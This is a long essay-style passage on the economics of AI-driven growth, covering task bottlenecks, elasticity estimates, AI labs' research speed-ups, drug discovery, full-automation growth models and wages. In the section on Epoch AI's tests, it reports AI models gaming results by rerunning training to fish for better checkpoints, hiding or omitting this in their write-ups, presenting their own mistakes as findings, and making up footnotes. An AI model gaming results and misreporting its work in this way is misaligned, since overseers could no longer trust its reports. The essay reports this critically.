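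Coey also argues that firms would aim their research at the bottlenecks. This seems the best of his objections, because it follows from the model. When most tasks are abundant, the scarce ones earn most of the income, so an inventor who automates one of them stands to make a fortune. He also suggests treating AI agents as digital workers, a third kind of input that firms can accumulate by investing. This would change the model less than it appears to, since the model already lets capital do any task a person can do once the capital is cheap enough. AI agents are capital of this kind, and it is unclear how soon they will be good enough at the remaining tasks. Coey grants that it is much easier to suggest extensions than to build them.

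*Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a post on the blog Bayesian Investor, also objects mainly to the timing. It discusses a later draft with σ at 0.2. The blogger expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, predicting that general-purpose robots will match a typical human worker around the end of this decade. The slow simulation implies the 2040s or later. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from present AI. As evidence of a break with the past, the post cites the research group METR's finding that AI can complete increasingly long tasks. Those tasks are cognitive, however, and extending the trend to physical work is the blogger's own prediction. Charles Jones cites self-driving cars as a warning, because they already looked close after a government-sponsored race in 2005, more than 20 years ago.

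Bayesian Investor blames the slow growth in the simulations almost entirely on the low σ. The model suggests otherwise. When capital's share of income is stable, growth in income per person is approximately

people's own improvement + (yearly share of remaining human tasks automated) / (1−σ)

If the population grows 1 percent a year and σ is 0.3, machines must take over about 20 percent of the remaining human tasks every year for total growth to reach 30 percent. At σ = 0.5, the requirement is still about 14 percent. ChatGPT's estimates of the historical pace are 1.7 percent a year for the private economy and about 4 percent for the computer industry. Within the range of σ that economists usually find, the dispute is mostly about the pace of automation, which would have to be roughly ten times the private economy's historical pace for the optimists to be right.

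Davidson and colleagues find that automation overcomes bottlenecks if it is fast enough, which implies a similar pace. In the earlier example, where AI does 20 percent of research tasks, a thousandfold increase in AI labour raises research effort fourfold at σ = 1 but by at most 25 percent at σ = 0.5. However, as AI takes over more tasks, people can concentrate on those they have left. Once AI labour is abundant, each halving of the human share of tasks raises effort fourfold at σ = 0.5. Research effort therefore grows as fast as it would at σ = 1 if the human share halves every time AI labour grows a thousandfold. On the trends that Cunningham and colleagues report, chips and software together increase AI labour about tenfold a year, so the human share would have to halve about every three years.

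A pace like that is conceivable in software research but much harder to imagine in drug development. Benjamin Jones similarly contrasts pure mathematics and software design with drug development and particle physics. Chip research falls in between.

Some weak links would remain even if no task needed people. Bayesian Investor expects energy to be the main limit after 2030. The Conversable Economist adds land and natural resources, which AI cannot create, and the time organisations and governments take to change.

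## What firms that already do research with AI have found

In the last quarter of 2026, AI companies used their own models to settle some of the best-known open problems in mathematics. In the same months, Google DeepMind reported that AI had not noticeably sped up its research as a whole. Weak links may explain the difference, since a laboratory's slowest essential tasks limit its pace. AI can also make a discovery less expensive without making it happen sooner, and a discovery adds to output only once somebody uses it to make something.

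### Proofs that a computer can check

On 18 October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus (OpenAI, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, 2026). By the next day, the proof also existed in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI. It had 17 million lines of Lean, and Lean's user community certified it a day later.

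People still did part of the work. Alpöge guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Mathematicians had also posed both problems long before. The proofs are therefore strong evidence that AI can solve problems, but weaker evidence that it can choose which problems to work on.

Lean matters to the economics because it checks proofs with almost no human labor. At 1,000 lines an hour, a person would need more than eight working years to read the first version of the Riemann proof. People still have to confirm that the theorem in the file is the one they meant to prove, but they don't have to trust the AI or follow its reasoning.

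These proofs show faster discovery, since the problems had been open for 35 and 167 years. The proofs alone are not enough to tell whether discovery also became cheaper, because that depends on what the companies spent on computing, including on failed attempts.

The gain in output is harder to see, even for a result that sounds practical. In November OpenAI proved that multiplying two large n-by-n matrices takes about n^2.25 steps and no fewer, as Andreas Maier explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). The previous best exponent was about 2.37. AI chips spend most of their time multiplying matrices, and for n = 10,000 the lower exponent seems to cut the work by two thirds. But the exponent leaves out a fixed multiplier, which in the earlier record methods is so large that they would only be faster for matrices too big for any real computer,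 so programs use older methods. Engineers would have to find out whether the new method avoids this problem before it could save electricity.

Verified software is closer to ordinary production. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, sometimes after fixing bugs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) compares this with seL4, an operating system kernel that took 20 person-years to verify. At $200,000 a year per expert, that work would cost $4 million, far more than most open-source projects could pay.

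The comparison exaggerates the saving somewhat. Klein and colleagues, who verified seL4, reported in 2009 that about nine of the 20 years went into tools and methods that others could reuse. They also proved that the whole kernel does what its specification requires. The new proofs cover narrower properties, for example that certain test programs cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Still, this is good evidence of cheaper discovery, because most of these libraries would probably never have had such proofs if people had to write them. Anyone who installs a repaired library benefits at once, but the benefit will barely show up in official statistics because the software is free.

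### Why more code has not meant faster research

The share of Google's new code written by AI rose from 25 percent in October 2024 to 50 percent by autumn 2025 and later to 75 percent, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Developers review this code. One complicated code migration took a sixth of the time it would have taken a year earlier.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at its AI laboratory, DeepMind. Some parts of the work were becoming automated, but people remained involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which Google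 attributed to more computing and organisational investment.

The share of code that AI writes is a poor guide to f, the share of tasks it performs. Writing code is only one step in changing a program, and someone still has to decide what to change and whether the result is right. If all code changes took equally long and the 12 percent made without human help took engineers no time, those changes would save engineers only 12 percent of the time they spend on code changes. Engineers also save some time on the other 88 percent, but the 12 percent figure doesn't measure how much.

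AI may still have helped keep the index on its trend. If β is above zero, progress slows unless research effort keeps growing, and AI may have supplied part of that growth. Google's finding is evidence against an acceleration up to October 2026, but it cannot show how fast progress would have been without AI.

*DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, in a *Financial Times* interview on 29 November, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the recent gains in quality and the faster release schedule. Google had released four versions of Gemini 4 in about five weeks. AI helps researchers design models, adjust settings, generate training data and find bugs, while people oversee the work.

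The interview took place after three more releases, so the situation may have changed since the report. But four variants of one model family in five weeks are not four generations of progress. The report is stronger evidence of overall speed than the interview because it is based on a measure of capability over time.

At Anthropic, AI wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's products by May 2026, and engineers' output per quarter had risen eightfold, according to PulseAugur's *Anthropic AI writes 80% of code, DeepMind accelerates science*, a machine-written news summary. The eightfold figure, even if correct, measures engineering output rather than the pace of discovery. If coding made up a quarter of a laboratory's work and became eight times as productive, research would speed up by much less. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) of 0.5, the gain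 would be 28 percent if staff kept their existing tasks and 42 percent if the laboratory moved the time saved to other tasks.

Gains on single components can be larger still. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 464* that Anthropic's model Fable wrote a GPU kernel (a low-level program that runs calculations on a graphics chip) that ran 18.7 times as fast as an already optimised baseline. The best attempt by the older Claude Opus 4.8 ran 14.4 times as fast as the baseline. But if that calculation took up a tenth of a system's running time, Fable's kernel would make the whole system only about 10 percent faster.

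Randomized experiments avoid some of the problems with companies' own figures. In METR's pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a script for fine-tuning an AI model run faster, with help from either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour result in about 4.4 hours, which made them 1.8 times as fast. Because both groups used AI, this doesn't measure the gain over working without it. The result also comes from a single task with an easily measured goal, the kind at which AI does best.

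Results on ordinary programming are much less clear. METR (2026) estimated in February that AI cut the time experienced open-source developers took by 18 percent, with a range from a 38 percent cut to a 9 percent increase. For newly recruited developers, it estimated a cut of 4 percent. The true gains could be much higher, because the developers and tasks that benefit most from AI may have dropped out of the experiment. Some developers report very large speed-ups, but METR found earlier that such reports can be unreliable.

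### When AI has to do the whole project

Research on AI itself has no equivalent of Lean. To find out whether a new training method works, someone has to train models with it and check that any improvement is not due to chance.

Epoch AI tested whether AI could go through this whole process (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It gave two models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 hours of GPU time each and no internet access, and asked each to invent a training technique that beat a strong existing baseline. Epoch compared the results with SDPO, a technique from a recent paper by human researchers that neither model had seen. In SDPO, an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

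Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Sol's method achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it also slowed training. After Epoch adjusted for the slowdown and excluded improvements outside the scope of the task, the figure fell to 15 percent.

Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to look good. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that the reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model being trained). It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol did not mention them at all in its own. A person therefore had to check everything, which offsets part of the saving from cheap AI labour.

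Newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training still did not match SDPO. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the method without identifying it as SDPO, while Fable 5.1 tried to build it and gave up after several failed experiments. The models were therefore limited by their ability to carry out ideas as well as to come up with them. The test compared them with only one human innovation, so the 15 percent figure is weak evidence about other problems, but the general finding is more convincing because models failed even when they had probably seen the solution.

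Epoch AI also tested AI on its own staff's work. *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes a first attempt in February with three tasks: rebuilding an interactive economic model, writing an article about a set of data, and moving a finished article onto two websites. No AI did any of them well enough to use. The rebuilt model looked fine but gave wrong predictions, and the agent that copied the article made up the footnotes.

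The group then turned this into a regular test, in which staff grade AI's work against the standards they apply to human employees. Tasks include designing graphics, planning research projects and running pilot experiments. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that in the October round the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported 82 percent for Fable 5.2 and 65 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra. None of the six models in that round met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre.

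An AI that scores 82 percent may be able to do less than 82 percent of the work, because the requirements it misses may be the hard ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing so little text that 22 percent of runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. An experiment with such a mistake can be worse than no experiment, however many of the other requirements it meets. In the November round, models also tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt.

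AI can save labour on these tasks even when a person has to fix its work, so a strict judgement that f is zero for them is too pessimistic. If a report takes a person ten hours, and checking and repairing AI's version takes six, the firm saves 40 percent of the labour. Epoch also removes tasks from the test once AI can do them. It dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate this step. The average score therefore covers only the remaining tasks, and f can rise even if the score stays the same.

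### Can more researchers make up for fewer chips?

AI laboratories need computing as well as people, because they test most ideas by training models. In the software feedback loop described earlier, AI researchers improve AI while the number of chips stays fixed. The loop can run for long only if research labour can make up for a shortage of computing for experiments.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) estimated σ between computing and research labour from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek over 2014–2024. They used a standard result about firms that keep their costs as low as possible:

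computing per researcher = constant × (wage / price of computing)^σ

If σ is high, a laboratory uses much more computing per researcher when the price of computing falls. If σ is close to zero, the laboratory keeps computing and researchers in nearly fixed proportions whatever they cost.

Whitfill and Wu found a σ of about 2.6 when they counted all research computing alike. They then assumed that useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the most advanced models of their time, and counted experiments instead. This gave a σ of about zero.

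A hypothetical example shows how the same facts can support both answers. Suppose computing becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, and laboratories come to use 1,000 times as much of it per researcher. The first method gives a σ of 3, since 10³ is 1,000. Now suppose the most advanced models have also become 1,000 times as large. A full-size experiment then costs 100 times as much relative to wages, but each researcher runs as many as before. The second method gives a σ of zero, because the number of experiments per researcher did not change when their price did.

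The disagreement is therefore about whether small experiments can stand in for large ones. If they can, a million AI researchers could learn a great deal on a fixed stock of chips; otherwise, most of them would have to wait their turn. AI researchers also run on chips, so a laboratory with a fixed stock has to divide it between running the researchers and running experiments. The data come from only four companies, which may have bought more chips because they expected larger models to work better, rather than because chips got cheaper. For these reasons, neither estimate should carry much weight in a forecast.

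The share of an AI laboratory's budget that goes to researchers indicates how much it could gain by replacing them. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier et al., 2024) estimated that research staff, including their equity, made up 29 to 49 percent of the cost of developing four large models, among them GPT-4. Most of the rest was computing hardware, and energy was 2 to 6 percent. American businesses as a whole spend about two thirds of their research money on staff. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on computing for research in 2024, most of it on experiments and other development work rather than on the final training of models it released.

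Suppose salaries are 40 percent of a laboratory's budget and AI replaces all its researchers for free. If σ is near zero, the laboratory gains only by spending the saved salaries on more computing, which makes research about 1.7 times as fast. At σ = 0.5, research becomes 2.8 times as fast, and above 1 there is no limit. If salaries were two thirds of the budget, research would become three times as fast even at a σ of zero. AI research may therefore gain less from free researchers than other fields do, at least where those fields can buy more of everything else they need.

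### Materials and medicines

In the physical sciences, AI has been most successful at proposing things to try. Benjamin Jones (2026), in *AI in Research & Development*, describes research as a search through endless possibilities, most of which lead to nothing useful. DeepMind's GNoME, trained on known stable materials, suggested about ten times as many new candidates that nobody had tested.

AI may also avoid a penalty that human researchers face when they move into new areas. Jones cites a study by Hill and colleagues, which found that scientists' papers have less impact the further the scientists move from their previous work, and that this penalty has grown since the 1970s. This fits Aghion and colleagues' suggestion that β may be lower for AI, which can absorb far more knowledge than a person. But Jones stresses that finding a promising material or protein is often the beginning of a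 research project. Someone still has to make it, test it and find a use for it.

Drug trials are a better test because they show how candidates perform after the design stage. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a biological target for treating idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a lung disease, and to design a drug that acts on that target, rentosertib. Choosing the target and arriving at a candidate took about 18 months. In a trial published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. Lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the highest-dose group and fell by an average of 20 in the placebo group. This is encouraging, but each group had fewer than 20 patients, and the result came about four years after the company chose the candidate.

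In the earlier example, a drug took five years to design and ten to test. Cutting the design time to 18 months would shorten the project by 23 percent. A higher success rate could matter more, since most drug development spending goes to candidates that fail.

Jayatunga and colleagues (2024), in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, counted 24 AI-discovered molecules that had completed phase I trials, which mainly test safety. Twenty-one (88 percent) succeeded, compared with 40 to 65 percent for drugs in general. If later phases had the usual success rates, the same number of candidates entering trials would yield about 60 percent more medicines. In phase II, where researchers first look for an effect on the disease, four of ten succeeded, about the normal rate. AI thus seems to design safer molecules but has shown no sign yet of being better at finding treatments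 that work. Ten trials are too few to rule out a moderate improvement, and companies may have picked easier targets for their first attempts.

Later results are mixed too. In May 2025 the company Recursion dropped REC-994, an AI-discovered drug for a disorder of blood vessels in the brain, after longer treatment failed to confirm early signs of a benefit. In December 2025 Takeda reported that zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug, had succeeded in two phase III trials, the last stage before a company applies for approval to sell a drug. The drug's designers had begun work about a decade earlier, and Takeda had not yet applied. The designers relied heavily on software that simulates the physics of molecules, so it is debatable whether AI deserves the credit.

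## What happens to growth when AI replaces workers in production

AI could also speed up growth without new ideas, once machines can do the work that ordinary employees do now and can build more such machines. The United States spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, according to Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*.

### When capital can build more capital

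Each year an economy saves a fraction s of its output and turns it into new capital, while a fraction d of the old capital wears out. The capital stock therefore grows at the rate

growth rate of K = s × Y/K − d

Whether people or AI do the work, capital's growth rate is the saving rate times Y/K, the yearly output per unit of capital, minus the share of capital that wears out each year. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) puts US capital at 3.5 years of output, so Y/K is about 0.29. If the country saves 25 percent of its output and 5 percent of its capital wears out each year, capital grows about 2 percent a year, roughly as fast as output usually does.

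Capital cannot grow much faster than that today because it has diminishing returns when the number of workers is fixed. If the capital stock doubled overnight, the ratio of output to capital (Y/K) would fall to 0.18. Saving would then add about 4.6 percent to the capital stock each year while 5 percent wore out, so the stock would shrink.

If machines can do every job, twice as many machines produce twice as much. Y/K then stays the same however much capital there is, and output grows as fast as capital:

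growth = saving rate × output per unit of capital − depreciation

With 25 percent saving and 5 percent depreciation, this gives:

| Yearly output per dollar of capital | Growth per year | Time for output to double |
|---|---|---|
| $0.20 | 0% | never |
| $0.33 | 3.3% | 21 years |
| $0.50 | 7.5% | 10 years |
| $1.00 | 20% | 4 years |
| $1.40 | 30% | 2.6 years |

Full automation could bring anything from stagnation to the fastest growth in history, depending on the yield in the first column. The yield also measures how fast machines can copy themselves. At a yield of $1, the economy's machines could duplicate themselves in a year if they did nothing else. More saving would also raise growth, but people can't save more than all of their income, while the yield has no such limit.

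Today's yield of 0.29 is a poor guide to the yield after full automation because it includes what people produce. Capital itself earns only about 11.5 cents a year per dollar. If machines that did all the work yielded no more than that, they would wear out faster than saving could replace them. The yield after full automation depends on how much a machine worker costs compared with what it produces.

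### What a machine worker costs

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, estimated the cost of an AI worker from the amount of computing a human brain does. Assuming 10^15 calculations a second and the prices of AI chips and electricity at the time, they arrived at about $15,000 per worker. In their model, AI workers use ordinary equipment just as people do, and a dollar of investment yields about $1.50 of output a year. Growth therefore reaches 30 percent a year at a saving rate of 20 percent if little capital wears out. But chips become outdated quickly. If 30 percent of capital needed replacing each year, the same growth would require a saving rate of 40 percent, which some East Asian countries have reached.

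Growth depends heavily on the cost of a machine worker. If the brain does 10^16 calculations a second, a higher estimate, each machine worker costs ten times as much. The yield then falls to about $0.30, and growth with 25 percent saving and 5 percent depreciation is 2.5 percent. The $15,000 cost also excludes a robot body. Erdil and Besiroglu mention industrial robots at about $100,000 each, and if every machine worker needed one, growth would be about 4 percent.

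Computing is unlikely to remain the main expense. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Robots, buildings and power plants have not become cheaper nearly that fast.

If machine workers became free but still needed the kinds of equipment that people use now, growth would depend on the elasticity of substitution (σ) between workers and equipment. Erdil and Besiroglu's model sets σ at 1, so its growth rate would have no limit. If σ is 0.5, the yield can rise only to about $0.71, which means growth of 13 percent. If σ is 0.3, the yield can rise only to about $0.42, which means growth of 6 percent. These rates are still very high for a rich country, but exceeding them would require better equipment, and therefore new ideas.

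### Production alone and research alone

*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) brings many such models into one framework and compares the two routes. Automating production raises growth dramatically under almost all standard assumptions, as long as machines become good enough substitutes for people. It is enough for the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour (σ) to rise above 1, even if some jobs remain human.

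Automating research alone has a less certain effect. If people still do the rest of the work, capital can grow in the long run only as fast as ideas and the population allow. With a β of 3 and a population growing 1 percent a year, fully automated research would raise the long-run growth rate of A only from 0.33 to 0.5 percent a year. Growth could be much faster for a while as firms moved a large amount of computing into research. Trammell and Korinek add that this faster growth might last in practice, because it would lead sooner to machines that can automate production.

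This comparison fits the model of Davidson and colleagues, in which growth explodes when the contributions from production and research sum to more than 1. Ordinary production contributes fY, so automating all of it contributes exactly 1. Production alone then gives steady growth at the rate in the table above. Any contribution from research makes the growth rate rise, because better technology lets each machine build more machines per year.

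Machine workers don't have to become cheaper for this to happen eventually. If the real cost of a machine worker stays at ten times a person's current wage, and real wages grow 2 percent a year, people will cost more than machines after about 116 years. Trammell and Korinek conclude that rapid growth is likely at some point as long as machines can do all work at some price. Their argument gives strong reason to expect rapid growth but little basis for predicting when it will start.

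### The case for 30 percent growth

Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth as world output rising to at least 30 percent above its previous peak within a year. This differs from the definition used so far, a growth rate that keeps rising. They offer three arguments for explosive growth, one of which is the low cost of machine workers.

Another model combines machine workers with research. Growth in this model can accelerate even if doubling all machines and machine workers less than doubles output, because new ideas add to what the extra machines produce. If research is as difficult as Bloom and colleagues found for the whole economy, a 1.6-fold rise in output would be enough.

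Their remaining argument does not depend on a lasting change in the growth rate. If AI could do 90 percent of all tasks almost without limit, output would rise 100-fold at σ = 0.5, by the same arithmetic as in Benjamin Jones's laboratory example. Growth would exceed 30 percent a year if that rise were spread evenly over less than about 17 years. But almost unlimited AI labor is a strong assumption. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the world's computing hardware at the time could run at most 100 million simulated workers, far fewer than the human workforce.

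Regulation is among the more serious of the nine objections Erdil and Besiroglu answer, because training advanced AI takes large data centres, which governments can find and control. They think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, since countries would have to cooperate for decades while the possible gains grew and AI became cheaper to train. During the Industrial Revolution, Britain banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but both left the country anyway.

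The British example shows how hard it is to keep a technology from other countries, but it is weaker evidence about rules on using a technology at home. A law that requires a doctor to approve every treatment is much easier to enforce than a worldwide limit on training, and it creates a task that only people can do. If σ is low, a few such laws could hold back a lot of output.

Energy and land are harder to dismiss as limits on growth, because a fully automated economy would still need both. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that energy use could rise about a thousandfold before it matched the sunlight reaching the Earth, and that built-up land could expand almost a hundredfold. Even if output needed land and energy in fixed proportions, it could therefore grow 30 percent a year for more than 17 years before the planet's size became a limit. People might still be unable to build power plants and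 factories fast enough. On that question, Erdil and Besiroglu point to China, which sustained growth of around 10 percent a year and briefly reached about 15. Explosive growth would require the whole world to grow at twice that peak rate.

Trammell and Korinek also find that fast growth is possible. Natural resources earn less than 5 percent of income. If their share stayed at 5 percent after full automation, long-run growth would be 20 times the rate of technological progress, so progress of 1 percent a year would produce growth of 20 percent a year. However, an economy that began with a yield of $0.33 would take about 110 years to reach even 12 percent. The constant share also assumes that σ between resources and everything else is 1. If σ were lower, resources' share of income would rise, and growth that relied on building more machines would eventually stop.

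Customers may also want some work done by people. Computers play better chess than any human, but spectators still watch human tournaments. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate how much output could rise if a fraction of tasks had to stay human and AI did the rest without limit:

| Tasks that must stay human | σ = 0.33 | σ = 0.71 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 89 times | 36,000 times |
| 10% | 32 times | 3,200 times |
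| 25% | 8 times | 128 times |

They find the right-hand column more realistic and conclude that a taste for human work is very unlikely to prevent explosive growth. This calculation is more fragile than it looks in the table. An eightfold rise over a decade is 23 percent a year, which is below their threshold for explosive growth. They also assume that everyone who loses a job to AI moves into the human tasks and does them equally well. If nobody moved, the rise would be twofold instead of eightfold.

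Critics also object to the assumptions about speed. *Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely. Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction* (Rinehart, 2024) argues that explosive growth would require businesses to adopt AI without friction and data centres to get their permits without delay. This overstates the requirement, since Erdil and Besiroglu found that investment delays of a few years lower growth only slightly in their model. But if firms need decades to reorganise around AI, the same gain would be spread over a much longer time.

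Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth this century at about even if AI can do nearly all work, and they consider any estimate below 20 percent unreasonably low. Their even odds are a judgement rather than a mathematical result. The arguments make a large acceleration after full automation plausible, but reaching the 30 percent threshold for explosive growth depends on cheap robots and fast construction, and there is little evidence for either.

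### Is research worth less than ordinary work?

Epoch AI argues that most of AI's economic value will come from automating ordinary jobs rather than research. It cites estimates that research by private firms added only 0.2 percentage points a year to US total factor productivity growth between 1988 and 2022. Including public research raises this to about 0.4 points, or a fifth of the 1.9 percent annual growth in output per unit of labour. Additional capital accounted for about half of that growth. By contrast, 10 percent more labour raises output by roughly 6 percent.

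The one-fifth figure leaves out the extra machines that higher income pays for in the long run. If capital earns 40 percent of income, 0.4 points of TFP growth eventually add about 0.7 points to growth in output per worker, over a third of the total. The figures also describe research in general, not chip research in particular. In the explosion condition, general research contributes at most 0.54 and ordinary production at most 1, which supports Epoch AI's ranking, but chip research contributes up to 5.

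Epoch AI also argues that most research jobs will be hard to automate. Its staff judged that only six of the 14 tasks listed for medical scientists needed only abstract reasoning. Many of the others require handling samples or running equipment. An AI that could do all 14 could probably do most other jobs too, so broad automation would come before full automation of research. This argument is convincing for laboratory science but much less so for mathematics and software, where the work isn't physical and AI already does difficult tasks.

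Erdil, Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI built *GATE* (2025), a computer model of broad automation. Investment in chips and AI research produces computing, which automates tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. An imaginary planner chooses the saving rate, which was fixed in the formula above, to make consumption over time as valuable as possible. The prospect of automation can therefore draw more money into chips. Building too fast raises costs, and users can tighten the limits set by energy or human tasks.

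*GATE* leaves out technological progress outside AI. The paper acknowledges that this may make its growth estimates too low, but including such progress would often send consumption to infinity, which the planner's calculation cannot handle. Leaving out shortages of training data could also make automation look too fast. Since users choose the assumptions, the model is more useful for finding out which ones matter than for forecasting growth.

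### Three scenarios for 2030

In a paper published by Anthropic's research institute in September 2026, Korinek and colleagues examine what partial automation could do within a few years. They use a task model with σ = 0.5 and divide workers into two groups. AI can take over tasks in cognitive occupations, such as management, sales and office work, which employ 62 percent of workers. It does not affect other jobs, such as building or nursing assistance, because the model excludes rapid progress in robotics. Cognitive workers who lose their jobs need time to find work elsewhere.

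The scenarios differ mainly in how much work AI can do, how often people use it for that work, and how much it helps:

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of workers' tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where AI is used | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Of the work done with AI, share fully automated | 50% | 75% | 90% |
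| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth that year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

A short formula explains most of the differences:

gain in TFP ≈ labour share × tasks affected × use × productivity gain

The formula uses the logarithm of the productivity gain, which is 0.45 in the substantial scenario, so TFP rises by about 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or 3 percent. GDP rises by more, 8 percent, because automated work needs machines and the capital stock grows by 14 percent. Capital has a weight of 0.4, so this increase adds the other 5 percentage points. Capital accumulation, which drives growth under full automation, therefore already accounts for most of the GDP gain here.

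The 15 percent growth in the extreme scenario comes from AI spreading quickly through cognitive work. Once AI does all of that work, growth would slow unless machines also took over physical work or research sped up.

Research contributes very little by 2030. In the model, research receives a fixed share of GDP, so even in the extreme scenario it gets only about a third more money. That raises the growth of ideas from 1.67 to 2.02 percent a year, but only towards the end of the period. By 2030 the stock of ideas is 0.6 percent larger than without AI. A permanent increase in research of this size would eventually add about 10 percent, but that would take decades.

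The model probably understates how much research contributes to growth, as Korinek and colleagues say themselves. New ideas in the model do not lead to better AI, which rules out the feedback loops that Davidson and colleagues study. Any AI self-improvement has to enter through the assumed productivity gains. The small contribution of research is therefore partly a result of the model's assumptions, although the slow accumulation of ideas outside AI is realistic.

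The economist Daron Acemoglu expects much less from AI. According to Korinek and colleagues, his 2025 estimate is slightly below the 1.6 percent of their modest scenario. He used the same basic method, adding up cost savings on individual tasks and weighting each by its share of spending, so the disagreement is mostly about the inputs. Because the formula multiplies these inputs, small disagreements about each one can lead to a very large disagreement about growth. The TFP gain is 20 times as large in the extreme scenario as in the modest one, although none of the inputs is more than three times as large.

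Acemoglu's method is sensible for AI that moderately cuts costs on a limited set of tasks. It is less suitable for full automation, because it is accurate only for small changes and leaves out the effect of AI speeding up research.

The scenarios hardly differ until 2027, so we cannot tell from current data which one is right. Korinek and colleagues do not assign probabilities to them. They estimate that in mid-2026 AI affected 14 percent of workers' tasks and that people used it for a tenth of that work. By their formula, this raised TFP by about 0.3 percent, too little to stand out in national statistics.

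### Wages when machines can do the work

Average wages rise in all three scenarios, but by much less than GDP. In the extreme scenario, the average wage is 9.7 percent higher than without AI. Cognitive workers earn 11.5 percent less, while workers in other jobs earn 34 percent more because their work has become the scarce input to production. Fewer people are employed, so total labour income is almost unchanged. Nearly all of the gain goes to owners of capital, whose income rises by 81 percent.

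Wages depend heavily on how fast firms can add capital. Automation increases the demand for machines, and if supply can't keep up, their owners can charge more for them. In the extreme scenario, a much less responsive supply of capital turns the 9.7 percent rise in average wages into a 9.2 percent fall. If firms could get any amount of capital at today's return, average wages would rise by 30 percent. Building data centres faster could therefore help workers as a group, even though it speeds up the loss of cognitive jobs.

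In the long run, once machines can do everything, the labour share falls towards zero in most of the models that Trammell and Korinek review. Wages could rise or fall. Trammell and Korinek compare robots to immigrants. If immigrants have different strengths from natives, natives as a group gain from trading with them, but if their skills are identical, wages return to their original level once there is enough equipment for everyone.

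Wages can also fall, because robots compete with people for capital. Suppose investors can buy either robots that work alone or tools for human workers. As robots improve, investors want a higher return from tools too, so workers get fewer of them. If capital earns 35 percent of income in the human part of the economy and robots improve 10 percent a year, wages fall unless workers' own productivity grows by more than 5.4 percent a year. Scarce land makes the outlook for wages worse, since robots and people then compete for land too.

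Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out where wages settle when compute can do all economically valuable work. Each kind of work is the sum of what people do and what compute does:

work done = hours of human work + compute used / compute needed to replace one hour

No employer would pay a person more than it costs to get the same work from compute. Restrepo finds that as compute grows, a worker's wage approaches what the compute needed to replace them could earn elsewhere.

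If better software halves the compute needed for every kind of work, an accountant's wage stays the same, because replacing the accountant takes half as much compute but each unit of compute produces twice as much in other work. The wage falls if AI improves faster at accounting than at other work.

In Restrepo's model, labour's share of income falls to zero even if wages don't fall, because compute keeps growing and the number of people does not. If compute did 99 times as much work as all people together, people would receive about 1 percent of income. Output would then grow with compute, whether or not anyone worked.

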